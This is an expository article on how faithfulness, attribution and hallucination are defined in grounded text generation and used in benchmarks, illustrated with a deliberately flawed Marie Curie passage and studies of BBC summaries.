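# Faithfulness and attribution in grounded text generation: definitions and their use in benchmarks

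## Generating text from a source: the terms and a test case

Grounded text generation is the production of text that must be supported by a given source, such as a single text, a table or a large set of documents. A summary must be supported by the article it shortens, a caption by the table it describes, and an answer about a company's leave policy by the policy itself. Most current systems are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, and they can produce fluent sentences that the source does not support. Researchers call such output hallucination. Its usual opposite is faithfulness, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines as "staying consistent and truthful to the provided source".

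Other authors use "faithful" differently, and the meaning of "attributed" varies at least as much. Together the two words cover at least four properties, and a sentence can have one without the others.

### The tasks and their sources

In summarization, the source is a document and the output is a shorter version of it. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation*, count summarization among the five main text generation tasks, along with open-ended writing, translation, paraphrasing and question answering. Question answering belongs to grounded generation only when the answer has to come from documents, which the user sometimes supplies. For example, one prompt in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of tests for language models, includes a document about window-cleaning robots. The user asks how the robots work and what will happen to human window cleaners, and the prompt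 includes an instruction to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

More often a program has to find the documents first. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every passage into vectors and picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator then used the question and those passages to generate the answer.

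Such a program always has more to draw on than the retrieved passages. Training leaves a great deal of information in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Lewis and colleagues called this store parametric memory and the document index non-parametric memory. On one benchmark, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy phrases from the passages would have scored zero on these questions, though clues in the passages may have helped with some of the answers. Newer models store far more information. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered 76.4% of the memory-only questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which were limited to questions that five openly downloadable models all got wrong. The method in *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains retrieved information into a parametric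 memory, so that the model can reuse it later without looking it up.

In table description, the source contains almost no sentences. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of more than 120,000 examples in which a system receives a Wikipedia table with a few highlighted cells and has to write one sentence about them. To create the reference answers, annotators (people who label or edit data for a study) took real Wikipedia sentences and deleted whatever the table did not support. One table lists the competitions of the sprinter Gabriele Becker. Its paired sentence said that she had won a German under-23 title before the 1995 World Championships. The table does not include that title, so the annotator cut the phrase, and also replaced "she" with the athlete's name. Annotators deleted something from 85.3% of the sentences. People who write about a table evidently draw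 on much more than the table, and a model that learns from their sentences will learn to do the same.

Some systems also show the reader where each statement comes from. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on such systems and found that 75% aimed to cite, 62% to attribute and 13% to quote, with some papers doing several at once. Citing means inserting markers that point to a source. Attributing is the broader notion of linking text to the sources behind it, and quoting puts their exact words into the answer. A standard RAG system does none of this, because it generates an answer from its passages without pointing back to them. Most systems that draw on outside evidence retrieve it before they write, but 18% write first and look for sources afterwards.

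What counts as the source also varies by task. Ji and colleagues point out that in dialogue it can be the conversation so far, a set of background sentences, or both. Developers tolerate more invention in dialogue because they also want the system to be engaging. Ji and colleagues also found that in much of the work on generating answers to open questions, the source is world knowledge in general, which means an answer is faithful exactly when it is true.

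### Claims, entailment and the models that check them

A claim is a piece of generated text that can be true or false. One sentence can contain several claims, while a greeting contains none. A source supports a claim when a reader can conclude from it that the claim is stated or implied there. The nearest established idea is entailment. One text entails another when a reader who accepts the first must accept the second.

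Authors differ on how strong that "must" is. In formal logic, the conclusion has to hold whatever the non-logical words mean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) contrasts this with semantic entailment, which fixes the meanings of the words first, so "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" even though the logical form of the two sentences doesn't guarantee it. Language researchers have mostly used an even looser definition. In the guidelines reproduced in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), a text entails a hypothesis h if a typical human reader "would infer that h is most likely true". The guidelines accept very probable inferences and let the reader assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive.

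Natural language inference (NLI) models learn to detect entailment from labelled pairs of sentences. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents the best-known early collection, which has about 570,000 pairs and the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A pair is a contradiction if the second sentence cannot be true of the scene the first describes, and neutral if it might or might not be. To check a summary, a researcher gives the NLI model the article as the first text and a sentence of the summary as the second.

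The fit is imperfect. Bowman and colleagues told their writers to use the caption of a photo "and what you know about the world", so a model trained on these pairs learns a relation that includes some outside knowledge. Annotators also agreed least about the neutral label, the one that a plausible addition to a source would receive.

A judge model is a general language model that receives the source, the text and a written instruction, and returns a verdict. It needs no special training, and the instruction can set a stricter rule than the NLI data did. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives its judge a document and one statement. Every fact in the statement must be in the document or "follow directly from it". The judge must answer no if the statement adds any detail, "even a plausible one", and may not use outside knowledge. An NLI model and this judge could give opposite verdicts on the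 same sentence even when both work correctly.

Judge models also make plain mistakes. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five models label summary sentences as faithful or not, and checked the labels on 492 sentences by hand. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on 29% in one dataset. These are small open models, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou expect that stronger ones may do better. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) combines the verdicts of several judge models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

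Some of the evidence usually offered for judge models concerns tasks other than checking whether a source supports a text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time about which of two chatbot replies was better. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judge models and put half of them in its top tier for agreement with people. Those models compared each answer with a reference answer rather than with a source document.

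### Agreement between annotators

Human judgement is the standard for both kinds of checker, and people disagree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead: α = 1 − D_o/D_e, the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and subtracted from one. It allows any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales.

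Suppose two annotators check the same 100 claims and agree on 92. If each marked 50 claims as supported, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.84. If each marked 95 as supported, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa drops to 0.16, even though the annotators agreed equally often. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It matters here because good systems produce mostly supported claims. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments on harms from AI, kappa was 0.000 on some subsets where one annotator had chosen the common label every time. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is more stable when one label is much more common.

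The same effect probably appears in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework in which people judge whether a text holds "according to" a given source. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of AIS ratings for news summaries and 88% for replies in conversations about Wikipedia topics, but alpha was lower for the summaries (0.69) than for the replies (0.79). Most of the summaries were judged attributable, whereas the replies split more evenly.

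Matching averages are weaker evidence than any of these measures, because a judge that is too harsh on some answers and too lenient on others can still produce the right mean. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. People and a judge model scored how well each answer rested on the retrieved text, from 0 to 2. The people averaged 1.632 and the judge 1.667, but kappa between them was only 0.400. The study calls this "moderate" agreement, while the scale that Han and colleagues print puts it at the top of "fair".

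### Four questions

"Faithful" and "attributed" can each stand for an answer to more than one of these questions:

| Question | Name | What has to be compared |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support the text? | Faithfulness | The text and the source |
| Is the text true? | Factuality | The text and the world |
| Can a reader trace the text to a named source? | Attributability | The text and a source that the system has identified |
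| Did the model use that source? | Reliance | The output and what caused it |

The names are a choice, and the literature does not use them consistently. Ji and colleagues cite one paper that treats the source as the "fact" when measuring factual correctness, which leaves no difference between factuality and faithfulness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites one paper on the faithfulness of summaries and another on the faithfulness of models' explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is much closer to reliance. The meaning of "attribution" also varies. Rashkin and colleagues introduce it as "the accurate use of source documents to support generated text", but in their test a reader only compares the text with the source, which cannot show what the model used.

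Their own experiment shows that a document can support a reply without having been used to write it. They trained one version of a question-answering model that was never given the document containing the answer, yet around 15% of its replies were both understandable and fully supported by that document. Similarly, when a system writes a first draft and then searches for sources, the source it finds may support every word of that draft but played no part in writing it. Text can also be true without being supported by its source. Ji and colleagues note that material a model adds to its source can be factually correct.

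A statement can be supported by its source and still be false if the source contains an error. Rashkin and colleagues do not judge factuality, and they treat source quality as a separate matter for whoever selects the source. A RAG answer that is based on five retrieved passages but names none of them is typically supported but not traceable.

### The test case

A short passage is enough to set the definitions against one another.

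> Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. She was awarded the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912.

The passage is invented and its second date is deliberately wrong. Curie received the Chemistry prize in 1911. Suppose that a system has this passage as its source and produces six sentences, with "she" meaning Marie Curie throughout:

- A: Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903.
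- B: She won the Chemistry prize in 1912.
- C: She won the Chemistry prize in 1911.
- D: She was born in Warsaw.
- E: She was born in Paris.
- F: "She won her second nine years after her first."

Sentence A leaves out the two people with whom she shared the prize. B and C differ only in the year, one taken from the passage and the other from the historical record. D and E name different birthplaces, and the passage contains nothing about her birth. F has no date and does not name a prize. To check it, a reader has to work out what "her second" and "her first" refer to and then subtract one year from the other. The result depends on whether the second date comes from the passage or from history.

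## Faithfulness: what it means for a source to support a text

Checking sentences A to E against the Curie passage requires a rule for when a source supports a sentence. Much of the work on faithfulness starts from a rule for summaries given in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). A summary contains a hallucination if it has a span (one or more consecutive words) that the source document does not support, and is faithful otherwise. The summary may paraphrase the document and include "any information that can be inferred from the document".

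### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

The main example in Maynez and colleagues' paper is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative primary for the London mayoral election. Several systems each summarized it in one sentence, and the researchers sorted the unsupported spans by where the material came from.

In an intrinsic hallucination, the system takes terms or concepts from the document and misrepresents them. For example, one summary of an article about a mayoral race began "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith", and another began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article names both men, but nothing in it indicates that Goldsmith had run before or that Khan had already been mayor.

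An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document. One system renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel does not occur in the article. Another system and the BBC's own journalist both gave 2016 as the year of the election, which is correct but also absent from the article. Neither definition depends on whether the material is true, although Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that make a summary better.

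### The 2020 study of BBC summaries

The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with its journalist-written introductory sentence. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and one by each of four systems. PTGEN was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article, and TCONVS2S was a convolutional network. TRANS2S and BERTS2S were transformers, the design behind today's language models, but only BERTS2S had been trained on other text before XSum. Three annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked the unsupported spans and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic.

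| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| TRANS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

More than 70% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. So did 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, which often included true information that was missing from the rest of the article. The best system depends on the type of hallucination counted. PTGEN, which has a copying mechanism, had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations but the most intrinsic ones, while BERTS2S had the fewest overall.

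These percentages include a summary only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words. The "faithful" column therefore includes summaries in which only one or two annotators marked a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues later checked the truth of the 1,869 of 2,000 system summaries (93%) that contained at least one marked hallucination, presumably counting those marked by a single annotator. Under the unanimous rule, the share of summaries with hallucinations is about 77%. Agreement on individual words was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.73.

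Annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google for the truth check. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Their detailed figures give about 94% for the four systems together and just under 90% for BERTS2S. However, the annotators judged each summary as a whole, so a summary with a correct date and a wrong name counted as erroneous. The share of individual additions that were false was probably lower. All four systems are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

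### How "intrinsic" came to mean "contradicted"

Within a year, the distinction had changed. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, defined an intrinsic error as a fact that the source contradicts, and an extrinsic error as one that it neither supports nor contradicts. They credited the term to Maynez and colleagues as if the two definitions were the same. Ji and colleagues did the same in their survey. In one of their examples, the source reports that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, while one that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the source has no information about this. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe this version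 as the standard one.

The change in definition reclassifies cases in both directions. "Former London mayoral candidate" was intrinsic under the 2020 definition because it reuses material from the article. Under the later definition it is extrinsic, because nothing in the article confirms or contradicts an earlier candidacy. Maynez and colleagues also count "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two. Nothing in the article contradicts that phrase, so it too would become extrinsic. The year 2021 in Ji and colleagues' vaccine example is intrinsic under the later definition, but sorting by origin would make it extrinsic because it does not occur in the source they print.

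The surveys do not always follow their own definition of intrinsic errors, and two of their examples fit the 2020 definition better. Huang and colleagues use a source that reads "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football.", which a system turns into "Jenny likes playing football". The source does not contradict this, since Jenny may like both. Ji and colleagues call "I like Roger Nadal the most!" intrinsic because the system has fused Roger Federer with Rafael Nadal.

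Contradiction can also be hard to establish. In their main example, Huang and colleagues treat "central Italy" in the summary as contradicting the source, where the earthquake struck "north of the city of Lucca". Whether it does depends on the location of Lucca, which is in Tuscany, a region usually counted as part of central Italy.

Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, writes the later definition in symbols, with I(x) standing for the assertions in the source. An output is intrinsically hallucinated if it contains an assertion logically incompatible with I(x), and extrinsically hallucinated if it contains one that I(x) does not entail. A consistent source never entails what it contradicts, so by these formulas alone every intrinsic hallucination is also extrinsic. In the accompanying text, Gumaan narrows the extrinsic kind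 to assertions that no accessible source can verify, which would exclude true additions such as "2016".

The older sense is still in use. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) defines an intrinsic error as one that misrepresents words from the source. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) uses nearly the same wording as Maynez and colleagues. Two studies can therefore report different intrinsic rates for identical summaries. Their combined totals for the two kinds are safer to compare, because a span is unsupported whichever category it falls in. Huang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both note that the automatic metrics of their time did not separate the two kinds.

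### *HalluLens* and the training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefined intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination again in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for language models. An intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the input or that the input does not support. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. Their reason for using the training data is that most requests to a language model now come without a source document, so there is often nothing else to compare the output with.

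The definitions give these results for the London example and three of the Curie sentences:

| Text | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Former London mayoral candidate" | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| C: Chemistry prize in 1911 | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| D: born in Warsaw | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| E: born in Paris | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Both |

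In the last column, everything unfaithful to the source is intrinsic. Sentence E is also extrinsic, assuming a model's training data give Curie's birthplace as Warsaw.

Bang and colleagues distinguish both kinds of hallucination from factual error. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and it answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris games, this answer is false, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another case, a document says the 2024 games took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", it gives the true location but hallucinates intrinsically, because its answer contradicts the document.

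Training data are an awkward standard because developers rarely publish them. Bang and colleagues also accept a statement if any part of the data supports it, so an error on a single web page could be enough to support a false statement. They use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. One of their tests asks a model 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages, without giving it a source, and measures the share of attempted answers that are wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an extrinsic hallucination rate of 45% on this test. This figure is not comparable with BERTS2S's extrinsic rate of 64.1% on the BBC articles, which is the share of summaries that contain words from outside their source.

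*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties extrinsic hallucination to the training data. There is some evidence that this kind of error needs different detectors from unfaithfulness to a source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tested methods that use a model's uncertainty to predict its errors, on the *HalluLens* tasks and on RAGTruth, a set of human-annotated outputs with their source texts. Methods that check several sampled answers for contradictions worked fairly well on the short *HalluLens* questions and less well on RAGTruth. Within RAGTruth, the methods ranked much the same on content that conflicted with the source as on content that had no basis in it. RAGTruth labels these two categories "evidence conflict" and "baseless information", which are clearer terms than "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". The study covered only three small models.

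### Three tests of support

All the definitions that refer to a source leave open what support is. There are three main candidates:

- **Strict entailment:** the claim is true in every possible situation in which the source is true.
- **Absence of contradiction:** the source does not rule the claim out.
- **A reader's judgment:** a reader would be justified in inferring the claim from the source.

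Sentences A and B pass all three tests. A follows from the passage if people who share a prize have each won it. B repeats the passage, and its wrong date doesn't matter because none of the tests checks whether a sentence is true. C fails all three on an ordinary reading. A literal reader could object that C doesn't contradict the passage, since Curie might have won the Chemistry prize in both 1911 and 1912, and Frederick Sanger did win it twice. So even a test for contradiction depends on the reader assuming that both sentences are about the same award.

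The tests give different results for D and E. Neither birthplace follows from the passage, and no reader could infer either one from it. But nothing in the passage rules them out, so both pass if absence of contradiction is enough. That test therefore accepts the false birthplace as well as the true one. It also becomes easier to pass as the source becomes less relevant, since an answer about a company's leave policy will rarely contradict a page about its car park.

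Despite this, Liu and colleagues' unified definition comes close to such a test. It labels each claim true, false or unknown relative to a "reference world", which can be a source document, and an output counts as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a model's answer gives a made-up capital for the fictional country of Freedonia and a population of two million. According to the retrieved document, the capital is false but the population is unknown, so the population claim alone would not make the answer a hallucination. Liu and colleagues present their definition as covering the earlier ones, but it leaves out most of what Maynez and colleagues called extrinsic hallucination.

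One could fix this by assuming that the source is complete, so that anything it omits is false. Liu and colleagues assume this in their example of a news summary. The assumption may be reasonable for a table of results, but the Curie passage is not a complete account of Curie's life, and treating it as one would make every statement of where she was born false.

A ranking can change depending on whether a source must entail a text to support it or merely not contradict it. Maynez and colleagues also ran an NLI model on their summaries. If only entailed summaries count as supported, BERTS2S comes first with 41.8% and the journalists come fourth of five with 32.8%. If neutral summaries count too, the journalists rise to 80.0% and BERTS2S to 79.6%, effectively tying for first. The exact percentages are not very reliable because the NLI model was trained on pairs of single sentences. Still, its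 entailment scores correlated better with the annotators' faithfulness judgments than any other automatic measure in the study, with a rank correlation of 0.431. ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with the reference summary, reached 0.197.

Strict entailment has the opposite problem, because it excludes conclusions that readers draw without hesitation. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "There are Algerians in Paris", which does not strictly entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country. Similarly, "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" does not strictly entail that some of them died. Readers infer that some did because they assume that a writer who knew everyone had survived would have said so. A summary that made either inference would be unfaithful under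 strict entailment, which is hard to accept.

Strict entailment is also far too weak when the source text is contradictory. No possible situation makes such a text true, so it strictly entails every claim. Retrieved documents often disagree. Suppose a system retrieves the Curie passage and a second document that dates the same Chemistry prize to 1911. Together they would strictly entail that she was born in Paris.

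Korman and colleagues define entailment by a reader's judgment, and most of their article is about how to word the definition. They start from the common guideline that a text entails whatever a typical reader would infer is most likely true. But someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle can infer that he very probably lost, and the text does not entail that he lost. So they drop the reference to probability. They also replace "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring", because readers overlook most of what follows from a text. Few people who read that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath will think about whether he has an extreme fear of bathing, though they would be justified in inferring that he does not. Finally, they require the inference to start from what the text expresses. Anyone reading "Lions are dangerous" can conclude that they are reading something,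 but the text does not entail this, because the conclusion comes from the act of reading and not from what the sentence says about lions.

D fails that last condition. A reader who knows where Curie was born has good reason to believe D, but the passage adds nothing to that reason. B passes even for a reader who remembers the correct year, because a person can infer a claim from a passage without believing the claim. In Korman and colleagues' example, "The moon is made of green cheese" supports "The moon is made of cheese".

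Their final definition is relative to a group of readers, such as chemists or New Zealanders, because what someone can justifiably infer depends on what they already know. Studies handle this differently. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), for example, annotators check the document alone before they consult outside sources.

Instructions also differ on how much inference they allow. Maynez and colleagues allow anything that a reader can infer from the document. The annotators in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* had to mark information that "could not readily be inferred from the source alone". Zhang and colleagues told their judge models to accept only what the document directly supports or trivially entails, and to answer "not faithful" when in doubt. BERTS2S summarized the London article as "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London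 mayoral election." To confirm this, a reader has to combine the primary result with a later mention of the race for mayor. A judge following Zhang and colleagues' instructions might well reject the summary, even though this is an ordinary inference.

A reader's judgment can also change as they read more of the source, whereas adding text never removes a strict entailment. Korman and colleagues quote a passage from the children's book *The Giving Tree* that ends "And the tree was happy." The passage supports the claim that the tree was happy until one reads the next sentence, "But not really." A program that checks a sentence against a short extract may therefore approve a sentence that the whole document does not support.

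Readers can disagree about whether a source supports a text. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, describes a basketball report that credited a team's "frontcourt" with most of the damage. Some readers called this a hallucination and others did not, because some took the word to mean two players and others three. Reiter also cites a report in which "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies" comes just before "Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". The game data strictly entail the sentence about Thomas, but he played for the other team. Most readers will wrongly conclude that he played for the Grizzlies, and Reiter would count the sentence as a hallucination.

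## Faithfulness and truth

A text can be faithful or unfaithful, and true or false, in any combination, as the Curie sentences show:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the passage** | A: Physics prize in 1903 | B: Chemistry prize in 1912 |
| **Not supported** | C: Chemistry prize in 1911; D: born in Warsaw | E: born in Paris |

Neither faithfulness nor truth implies the other, since B is faithful but false, and C and D are true but unfaithful. Someone could accept D as a harmless addition but reject C because the passage contradicts it.

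Faithfulness guarantees truth only under two assumptions. The first is that the source statements supporting a claim are true. Errors elsewhere in the source do not matter. For example, the wrong date in the Curie passage does not affect sentence A, which is supported by the other sentence. The second assumption is that a claim supported by true statements is also true. This holds by definition for strict entailment, but not always when a reader judges support. A reader may justifiably infer from "most of the passengers survived" that some died, even if all of them survived. Sources also go out of date. A 2015 article that calls Joe Biden the vice president supports a description that was correct in 2015 but wrong in 2021.

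A generated text can be true but unfaithful to its source, because no article or table states or implies every truth that the text might contain.

### The dispute over true additions

Researchers disagree most about sentences like D. Maynez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was "no consensus" on whether a summary may contain true information that is missing from its document. The case for allowing it has three premises:

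1. Readers want to understand the subject, and a document often leaves out something they need for that.
2. Systems can supply the missing information correctly.
3. A correct and helpful addition does the reader no harm that outweighs the benefit.

To support the first premise, Maynez and colleagues point out that human writers draw on what they know when they summarize. A sports report, for example, is more engaging if its writer understands the game. Maynez and colleagues accept an addition if it improves the summary and the result is "factual with respect to the document and the associated background knowledge". Some true statements fail this condition. In their truth check, annotators had to mark a summary as not factual if it contradicted the document, so they would have had to reject sentence C even though it is true.

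Accepting true additions raises some systems' scores more than others'. When Maynez and colleagues also counted unfaithful summaries that all three annotators judged factual, BERTS2S's score rose from 26.9% to 34.7% and PTGEN's from 24.7% to 27.3%. The order of the four systems stayed the same, but BERTS2S's lead over PTGEN grew from 2.2 to 7.4 percentage points.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example of a helpful addition. A BBC article about asylum seekers refers to Jean-Claude Juncker only as "Mr Juncker". The summary, generated by the model BART, correctly adds his first name and his position as European Commission President, so readers can see why his proposals matter.

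Cao and colleagues also tested how often such additions are true. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities from 800 BART summaries of BBC articles, first against the article and then, if necessary, against the web. The articles supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were true additions and 421 were false ones, so 51% of the additions were true. The remaining 55 misrepresented something in the article, and Cao and colleagues left these out of their experiments. With those included, 48% of the unsupported entities were true. Cao and colleagues counted an addition as false when they found no evidence either way, so the real share may be somewhat higher.

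The figure is far above the under 10% that Maynez and colleagues reported, probably in large part because they judged whole summaries rather than single entities. The studies also evaluated different systems.

Systems may add information because their training examples do. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, found that 59.9% of the places named in the BBC journalists' summary sentences do not occur in the article. For example, one article reports a fire at Plasgran in Wimblington, and the journalist's sentence mentions a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire. Wikidata, a public database of facts, links Plasgran to plastic recycling and Wimblington to Cambridgeshire. Dong and colleagues could reach 31.6% of the missing places by following a single link from something named in the article. They argue that an addition can be traced to its origin through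 such links. However, following single links yields an average of 790 facts about places per article, so some of these matches may be accidental. Dong and colleagues warn that a linked fact may not be relevant.

People who want summaries to be strictly faithful can accept the first premise and reject the other two. They object to the third because a reader cannot check an addition against the source. A reader who has only the Curie passage cannot tell D from E. Even when an addition is true, the reader must either trust the whole summary or look elsewhere. A system could make checking easier by showing the Wikidata link between Wimblington and Cambridgeshire. But the addition would then have its own source, so a strict reader could accept it and still hold that every claim needs support.

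The objection to the second premise is that no one can rely on a system to add only true information. Half of BART's additions were false or unverifiable, and filtering them out is hard. Cao and colleagues built a detector that uses two probabilities for each entity e:

p_prior(e) = P(e | c) and p_posterior(e) = P(e | c, S),

where c is the rest of the summary and S is the article. One model guesses the entity from the summary alone, and another also sees the article. False additions tend to get low values from both. The detector compares an entity's two values, and whether it occurs in the article, with those of entities that people have already labelled. It was right about whether an entity was true 91% of the time, against 81% for a method that treated everything absent from the article as false. But when it had to sort entities into supported, true additions and false additions, it recognized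 only 56% of the false additions. Of the entities it labelled as true additions, 39% were something else.

Additions from a model's memory can also become false over time. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, had PEGASUS, a summarization model trained on older text, summarize articles from 2020 to 2022 about politicians whose offices had changed since 2019. One article from 2021 began with "President Joe Biden's mission" to speed up vaccinations, and PEGASUS wrote that "Vice President Joe Biden" had signed the orders. Outdated information appeared in 39.81% of its summaries of BBC articles but only 3.94% of its summaries of CNN articles. Cheang and colleagues attribute the higher BBC rate to the BBC training sentences, which often contain names missing from the article. The examples that taught the model to add background probably also taught it to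 rely on outdated memory. These rates are for an old model on deliberately difficult articles, and many of the errors contradict the article instead of adding to it. Still, the model's memory would be just as outdated when it adds facts the article doesn't mention.

Correcting a summary with outside knowledge has mixed results. Dong and colleagues used a model with a built-in store of Wikidata facts to replace entities in summaries. Among entities absent from the article, the share that matched the journalist's sentence rose from 68.7% to 73.4% for places but fell from 66.8% to 50.1% for organizations.

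A program that enforces strict faithfulness badly can also introduce factual errors. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (2022) includes an example in which BART's summary of a BBC article correctly placed the E3 gaming show in Los Angeles, although the article did not mention that city. An older correction method changed "Los Angeles" to "Mexico", which made the sentence false. Deleting the place would have satisfied the strict rule without adding an error.

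*Thomson* (2026) describes an evaluation suite that still applies the strict rule. It reuses 1,250 of the summaries collected by Maynez and colleagues, and models must judge whether the article "directly" supports each one. Under this test, the correct year 2016 in the London mayoral summary is an error, even though Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept it.

The two sides differ mainly in who they expect to check the text. An editor who verifies every name can let a system add background, but this is risky for a reader who has only the summary and its source. Labelling support and truth separately, as Cao and colleagues did, gives both kinds of user the number they need.

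### When the source is wrong

Sentence B raises the opposite problem. A system that repeats the passage is faithful, but it passes on an error it may have been able to recognize. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues formalized this situation in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) as a knowledge conflict, in which a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. They treated over-reliance on memorized knowledge as the fault and as the cause of hallucinations.

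Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *FaithEval* on the same view. In about 1,000 of its 4,900 problems, the passage contradicts common knowledge. For these, they took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong answer. For example, one question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage describes the magnetic properties of wood. The model being tested is told to use only the information in the passage, so the correct response is "Wood is magnetic".

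GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage and scored 47.5% with the false passage. The first figure counts true answers and the second counts false ones, so the difference does not mean the model lost half its ability. A model that ignored every passage and always answered truthfully would score close to zero on the second test. People scored 95% on a subset, which suggests the passages make the intended answer clear. The models all date from September 2024 or earlier.

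Developers mainly train models to be accurate about the world, while *FaithEval* requires models to set that knowledge aside, a tension Bang and colleagues also note. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to a passage.

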